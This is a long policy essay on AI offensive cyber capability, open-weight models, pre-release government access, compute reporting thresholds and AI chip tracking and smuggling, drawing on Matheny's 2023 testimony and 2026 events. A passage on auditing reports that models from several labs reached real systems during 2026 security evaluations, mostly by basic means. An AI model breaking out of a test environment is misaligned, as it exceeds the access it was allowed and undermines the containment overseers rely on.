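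So the second prediction is about half true. AI already replaces ordinary skill in real attacks, but the evidence that it can replace elite skill comes from tests. That gap did little to reassure the NCSC. A week after saying that the autumn's attacks contained nothing new, it responded to the December test with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

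### Attack against defence

Matheny's "I do not know" looks sound in hindsight. The companies in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview for defence, and some were impressed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated it on par with elite security researchers, according to Epoch AI. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said the strongest models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses) in under three weeks.

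Palo Alto Networks and another Glasswing partner, Cloudflare, both noticed that Mythos Preview could combine minor flaws into a serious attack. Seeing these combinations helped the companies decide which minor flaws to fix first, but an attacker could use the same combinations to break in. Epoch AI expected that if such abilities became widely available, defenders would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

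AI can find flaws for both attackers and defenders, but only defenders have to repair them on every affected machine. Martin reported that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses very little if a tool crashes a server, while a hospital that lets an AI system alter its network could shut down its own wards. Even ordinary repairs can cause trouble when done quickly. Johnson notes that American policymakers were dealing with outages that seemed partly due to the rush to fix flaws found by AI.

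Defenders also have some advantages. Fast, automated attacks leave many traces for them to follow. Matheny told Rosen that victims discovered most attacks weeks afterwards, and he hoped that pattern recognition could catch attacks in progress.

Defenders can also move first, as Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary who sits on RAND's board, argued in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. He said that whoever uses AI first gets a large but temporary advantage, whichever side it favours in the long run. Project Glasswing was an attempt to give that advantage to defenders. Attackers could also gain it by moving first. RAND's Jim Mitre warned a Senate subcommittee of a model so good at exploiting an enemy's weaknesses that it would allow "a splendid first cyber strike" (Mitre, 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*).

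### The dispute over open-weight models

If restricted access keeps the strongest tools away from amateurs, it matters a great deal which models companies let people download. Matheny urged caution about open sourcing because people could misuse the models. Senator Blumenthal answered that his bill aimed at greater transparency and that open sourcing was one way to get it.

They were partly talking about different things. Blumenthal's bill concerned children's safety online, and he wanted people to be able to see how platforms choose what to show children. Publishing that kind of algorithm mainly lets outsiders inspect it, while publishing a large language model also lets attackers remove its safeguards.

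Clement Delangue made a fuller case for openness three months later, at the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's hearing *Artificial Intelligence: Advancing Innovation Towards the National Interest* (2023). Delangue runs Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models, so his business depends on openness. He told the committee that secrecy slows the United States more than China. Openly published research had driven most of the recent progress in AI, he said, and open models let small companies compete with large ones and let universities and civil society hold the large ones to account. He also favoured some precautions, such as documentation and releasing models in stages.

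At the same hearing, Matheny called for developers to have the largest models red-teamed before publishing them, because afterwards they would be "unable to take it back". This request was much narrower than a ban.

The attacks of 2026 support him on that point. Loui, the CrowdStrike analyst, said that attackers were doing well enough with older open models whose safeguards are easy to overcome. Nobody can recall copies of those models. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can at least close an abusive account when it finds one.

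But Johnson's example of such a model is DeepSeek, which is Chinese, so an American rule would not have prevented its release. Attackers also bought access to commercial models from illegal resellers, so keeping a model closed only partly keeps it from them. Open models also help defenders who were not invited into Glasswing. Epoch AI cites a start-up's claim that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

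As for Delangue's claim about China, the strongest results in the tests described above came from closed American models, so secrecy has not obviously ended the United States' technical lead. It may still have harmed smaller American companies badly, which those tests wouldn't detect.

On balance, the evidence supports Matheny's June proposal for the very largest models, where a mistake is permanent and the new abilities are greatest. The case is much weaker for smaller models. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, testing before release delays the developer and protects hardly anyone.

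### Standards, audits and purchasing power

In his answers to senators, Matheny explained the regulatory framework that his written statement had left vague. NIST and international bodies would set standards and build facilities for testing AI systems, and independent auditors would verify that a system met the standards. Federal agencies would refuse to buy systems that didn't.

He told Peters that this last part would affect much more than the government's own purchases. The government would not be the main customer, but he thought companies would find it made business sense to bring their systems as a whole up to the standard, presumably because that is cheaper than building a separate version for one buyer.

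A purchasing rule of this kind is attractive because Congress needn't create a regulator or a licence. But a company can ignore the rule by not selling to the government, and so can a foreign laboratory that gives its model away. Matheny later proposed also using federal contracts with cloud providers, which would reach some developers who had no interest in government customers.

Delangue wanted rules for particular uses of AI in particular industries, as with ordinary software. When the House committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, asked about that approach, Matheny replied that nobody may know enough about the largest models to specify their uses in advance. This is a good argument for testing the model itself, because a regulator of medical software could approve a chatbot for summarising patients' notes without checking whether it could also hack the hospital's computers.

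Rumman Chowdhury, who had led work on accountability for machine learning at Twitter, told the committee that there were too few properly trained auditors. She added that threats of litigation often silence outsiders who look for flaws, and asked for legal protection for them. Testing also carries risks. According to Martin, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026, in most cases by basic means. Independent auditors would have to contain the models they test, which even the developers might have failed to do.

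Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, doubted that Congress knew enough to design a licensing system, in which a developer needs permission to proceed. She was more comfortable with registration, which would let the government keep watch and step in to prevent harm without approving each model first.

### Government access before release

By 2026 the United States was testing models before release, though not in the way Matheny had proposed. According to the James Madison Institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, runs voluntary evaluations, and Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024.

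In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that went further, calling for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. It also set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could work together on software flaws. Just Security points out that the order expressly did not create a licence, and argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed one without statutory authority.

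The government soon used an authority of that kind. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5 (Lawfare, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). Anthropic had released them only days earlier. The Brennan Center (2026) calls the measure a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. A company can't easily tell which users of a public chatbot are foreign, so withdrawing it from everyone was probably the simplest way to comply. The models returned on 1 July. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

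The reported reason was security, described only in general terms. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) refers to "security fears", and PYMNTS to "potential security concerns". Since the executive order was about cybersecurity, the most likely worry was the models' hacking ability. But "security" could also mean that a foreign government might use the models for something other than hacking, and a safeguard against hacking would do little about that.

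The Foundation for American Innovation and the progressive Center for American Progress have quite different politics, but both concluded that the voluntary system was really a licensing system. The Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) notes that the administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it.

The biggest departure from Matheny's proposal is that the 2026 framework was not published. Companies that can read a standard know what to fix before an auditor arrives. Under an unpublished framework, developers can only guess what officials will object to, and the public can't tell whether a model passed because it was safe or because officials favoured its maker. Matheny also wanted independent auditors to check compliance, while in 2026 officials made the decisions themselves.

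Export controls also differ from audits because they depend on who receives a technology and where, while an audit examines what the technology does. If Fable 5 really could have helped an amateur attack a power grid, an American amateur would have been as dangerous as a foreign one.

PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, called the new system "opaque, almost vibes-based" and blamed a failure to prepare or hire the necessary experts. Matheny had asked for such hiring in his sixth recommendation.

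His own plan would have been far slower in an emergency, because purchasing standards take years to write and could not have removed a model from the market within days of its release. Speed mattered a great deal if officials had strong evidence that Fable 5 was dangerous, but they did not give the public enough information to judge whether they did. Neither approach would have done much about the older open models that attackers were using by the autumn. The best protection against those was still to fix known weaknesses promptly, as the NCSC advised.

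## Tracking AI chips and reporting large training runs

Matheny's fourth recommendation was to treat AI chips as critical infrastructure and consider tracking their location and use. Tracking could help officials learn that someone is building a model, which they need to know to test it before release.

AI chips only partly fit the usual meaning of critical infrastructure, which is things like power stations, whose loss hurts the people who depend on them. If a thousand chips disappear from a warehouse, nobody loses power, and the harm depends on what the new owner does with them.

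Chips are still the easiest ingredient of AI to control because they are physical objects that inspectors can count, while research papers and trained models can be sent abroad as files in seconds. Few companies can make the best chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns.

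Cloud computing was concentrated too. At the June 2023 House hearing, Lofgren said that basically three companies had enough computing capacity for the largest language models. According to the House transcript, Shahin Farshchi, a venture capitalist testifying at the hearing, saw this as a threat to competition and wanted the government to help their rivals. But this concentration also makes oversight practical, because a government can learn a lot by questioning a handful of suppliers. Matheny's policy would therefore become harder to carry out as Farshchi's succeeded.

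### From an idea to numbers

Six weeks after the March hearing, Matheny gave much more detail to a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee. In *Artificial Intelligence: Challenges and Opportunities for the Department of Defense* (2023), he called for strong export controls on leading AI chips and chip-making equipment, a more definite position than he had taken when Peters asked about export bans. He would still have allowed licences for harmless uses of chips that could be slowed down remotely if necessary. He also wanted defence contracts to require cloud providers and AI developers to run know-your-customer checks.

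The last part of his plan was to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry, to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. His examples of "large" were clusters with more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs using more than 10²⁷ bit operations, and models with more than 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside them.

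Bit operations are an unusual unit that accounts for how many binary digits each calculation handles. One operation on 16-bit numbers, the usual kind in 2023, counts as sixteen bit operations, so 10²⁷ bit operations equal about 6 × 10²⁵ operations on 16-bit numbers.

In June, in testimony that RAND published as *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (CT-A2824-1), Matheny used 10²⁶ ordinary operations instead. This unit is simpler than the bit operations he used in April, but a change in number precision affects it more. A chip can typically do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a developer who switched to 8-bit numbers would reach the June threshold in about half the time on the same hardware, while the count in bit operations would hardly change.

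The thresholds for chips and training runs would have covered very different organisations. Suppose a company has 1,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's best chip in 2023, and gets 40 percent of that speed in practice. Together the chips do 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, so reaching 10²⁶ operations would take about eight years. Finishing in three months would take about 32,000 chips. The 1,000-chip threshold would therefore have covered many organisations with no prospect of training a leading model. The parameter threshold was also low. OpenAI's GPT-3 had passed it in 2020, with a training run about 300 times smaller than 10²⁶ operations.

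Matheny's plan would impose safety testing through federal cloud contracts. He compared it to the Common Rule, which protects people who take part in research. He told Representative Ted Lieu that a federal contract with a research organisation can extend that rule to the organisation's partners, even on work the government doesn't fund.

### The executive order and RAND's part in it

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, used the Defense Production Act much as Matheny had suggested. It required companies above its thresholds to report their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of red-team tests.

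| | Matheny, April 2023 | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | 10²⁷ bit operations (about 6 × 10²⁵ operations at 16 bits) | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
| Computing cluster | 1,000 AI chips | 10²⁰ operations a second (about 100,000 chips at 10¹⁵ each) |
| Trained model | 100 billion parameters | No separate reporting threshold |

The order's two main thresholds are more consistent with each other than Matheny's. A cluster just large enough to require reporting could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month at 40 percent of its capacity. The order also told the Commerce Department to propose requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models, a measure similar to Matheny's know-your-customer checks.

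No publicly known model had reached 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed the order, so it was aimed at the next generation of models. The Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but had not finished them when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. That was too early to tell how well the order worked.

In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in drafting the order, including the reporting requirements. It cited a recording of an internal RAND meeting and an AI researcher who knew about the drafting. Politico also reported that RAND had received more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It said the reporting requirements closely matched Open Philanthropy's priorities. RAND replied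 that sharing its expertise with policymakers is part of its purpose, and defended its independence.

The claim about RAND's role is easy to believe, since Matheny had publicly proposed the same legal authority and the same 10²⁶ figure months earlier. Showing that the money changed RAND's advice is much harder, because Matheny had worked on catastrophic risks long before 2023 and the funder may have chosen someone who already agreed with it. The thresholds also don't look like an attempt to burden small competitors, because only the richest developers could afford a training run that large.

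The lack of disclosure is a better ground for criticism. RAND's policy is to disclose who funded its published research, but testimony doesn't count as published research, and neither Matheny's March statement nor his April one names a private donor. The senators could see that RAND worked for the Defense and Homeland Security departments, but not which philanthropists paid for its work on AI.

### How better algorithms weaken a threshold

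A fixed threshold also has a technical weakness, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. The main threshold in Biden's order would therefore have missed some of the most capable models in the world.

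*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If that rate held for three years, efficiency would rise 216-fold, and a training run of about 5 × 10²³ operations in late 2026 could match one of 10²⁶ operations in late 2023. The true rate is uncertain and probably differs between tasks, but even half the estimated rate would make a fixed threshold obsolete within a few years.

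Lowering the threshold every year helps only for some purposes. If the government wants to know about every model that could help someone make a pathogen, it has to lower the threshold as algorithms improve, and more and more developers will have to report. If it mainly wants to know about the most advanced models, it would do better to question the few companies that make them, whatever the size of each training run.

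Kaplan's statement also gives a reason to require reporting. He wrote that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models had typically been too high. Outsiders learned this because Anthropic chose to publish it, but a reporting requirement would have given officials the figures routinely.

He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers need it for experiments and for serving customers as well as for the training run that produces a model, and a count of a company's chips covers all three uses. Matheny's crudest threshold, 1,000 chips, has therefore held up better than his more precise one. It would still identify every leading developer, though officials couldn't use it to determine which model to examine.

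### Smuggling and the Chip Security Act

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It is hard to know how many get there anyway. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in May 2025 that there was "no evidence" of smuggling, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*.

In December 2025 the Justice Department described a smuggling network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. People in the network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company and falsified the shipping papers. These tricks can fool a customs officer, but they would not change the location reported by a chip that tracks its own position.

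A bipartisan group of eight House members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require that kind of check, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The more flexible version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, statements from the companies, and location signals from the chips.

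These methods differ greatly in strength. A company willing to smuggle chips will also sign a false statement that it hasn't. Inspections are better, but the bill calls only for "periodic" ones. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a company with advance warning could move incriminating evidence, which is why nuclear inspectors also make surprise visits.

The committee also lengthened the bill's timeline. Commerce would have one year to require a basic mechanism, up from 180 days in the 2025 version. It would have two years to assess stronger ones, and up to two more to require them if it chose to. If the bill became law in December 2026, the stronger mechanisms might not be required until around the end of 2030. The department could also keep a record of where every exported chip is and who uses it, but wouldn't have to. That record is the part of the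 bill closest to Matheny's March 2023 proposal.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

The signal method works because nothing travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip replies, and the server times the round trip. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most about 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server.

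Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip should be nearby in Malaysia. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds to respond. A response in 10 milliseconds rules out Hong Kong and the rest of China. A slow response proves much less, because a busy network or an indirect cable also causes delay. Using several servers narrows the area further, since the chip has to be within range of all of them.

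The chip must also sign its answer with a secret cryptographic key. Otherwise a smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Malaysia to answer in the chip's place.

CSET, the think tank Matheny founded, estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not to distinguish nearby data centres, and it could be too coarse close to a border. Voltgrid News also reports that a well-resourced adversary might be able to fake a chip's location.

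### Whether tracking is feasible

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", Newsroom America reports. But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

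Foster wants the bill to pass, so his memory of a private conversation is weak evidence by itself. But he is a former physicist who has designed chips, and independent experts Reuters interviewed in 2025 agreed with him that the technology was readily available. Alphabet uses similar technology to track its AI chips across its data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

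Nvidia's conduct has since undermined the association's objection. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require companies outside the United States that buy AI chips and rent them out, known as neoclouds, to use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool already monitored more than 100,000 chips. The tool uses communication delays and other data from the servers, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026).

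The association still has a point about hostile users, because a tool that works for customers who install it willingly may fail against smugglers who tamper with the chip or never connect it to the internet. Fleet Intelligence also relies on signed reports, which Nvidia supports only in its two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to Voltgrid News. The H100s and H200s in the Justice Department's case are older. The bill would make companies tell the Commerce Department when a chip goes silent or is tampered with. From those reports, officials could learn that a chip may be missing but not where to find it.

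An executive at an American server company told Martin that honest customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance.

Remote throttling, which Matheny suggested in April 2023, is much harder to win support for than tracking. A foreign buyer has good reason to avoid a chip that someone in another country can slow down, and anyone who stole the means of control could disable a friendly data centre. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, and the company replied that its chips had no kill switches. The Chip Security Act doesn't require throttling, but Foster told reporters he planned a stricter bill for 2027 that would require an advanced chip to have a verified licence before it could connect.

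### The December 2026 hearing and the defence bill

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. This reversed his position of May 2025 and removed the simplest argument against tracking chips, which was that there was no smuggling to stop.

Shortly before the hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two related bills to the annual defence authorisation bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that he had not signalled support for them before. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed and that the text could appear within days. Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year for more than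 50 years.

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chip-making equipment and give allied countries 150 days to align their own controls. Dewey Murdick, then CSET's director, told the House in June 2023 that export controls work only if allies apply them together. Beijing called the curbs a threat to global supply chains in July 2026, when lawmakers first moved to put the three bills into the defence package (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

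None of this was law by 5 December. A year earlier, Nvidia, with White House support, had lobbied to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence bill. Scott's approval made a repeat less likely, but Congress had yet to vote on the final text.

Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged" to show which country it goes to. Tagging covers the first half of Matheny's recommendation, but the second half, finding out what people use the chips for, is harder.

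### Rented chips and copied models

A chip in Malaysia can pass every location check while a company in Beijing uses it over the internet. The checks use signal delay to measure how far away the chip is, so they can't reveal who is renting it or whether the renter is designing a drug or a cyber weapon.

BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, issued a rule in November to close this route (BIS, 2026). Under the rule, as described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres already providing that much compute to such companies have 90 days to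 get a licence. BIS also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 1,000 × 16, or 16,000 points, so the limit is about 750 such chips. That is close to the 1,000 that Matheny suggested in April 2023 and far too few to complete a 10²⁶-operation training run in a reasonable time.

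The rule adds up the compute in data centres that are linked to work as one, so an operator can't avoid it simply by dividing chips between connected buildings. A customer might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected companies, which would make it hard to train one large model but would be less of a problem for running many copies of a finished one.

Enforcement depends on knowing who the customers are. Nvidia now asks neoclouds for customer lists before it allocates chips to them, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). This is a private version of the know-your-customer check that Matheny wanted in defence contracts. It can identify a Chinese customer who rents openly, but a shell company registered elsewhere may go undetected, and even a truthful list doesn't show what each customer is doing.

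Developers can also get around the chip controls through distillation, in which they send large numbers of questions to a stronger model and train their own model on the answers. The stronger model runs on chips that its American owner holds legally, so checking the chips' location would not reveal the distillation. Distillation can also make the new model's training run much smaller, which makes a reporting threshold less useful.

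In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. Reuters reported in November that one American official said the American government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Even with distillation, those developers need chips to train their models and serve customers, so export controls still hinder them to some extent.

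Measures that would help against distillation apply to the companies that own the models. Matheny's April 2023 statement included two: know-your-customer checks by AI developers and stronger cybersecurity against the theft of large models. Theft evades the chip controls more completely than distillation does, because a thief who copies a finished model gets the result of a huge training run without doing any of the training.
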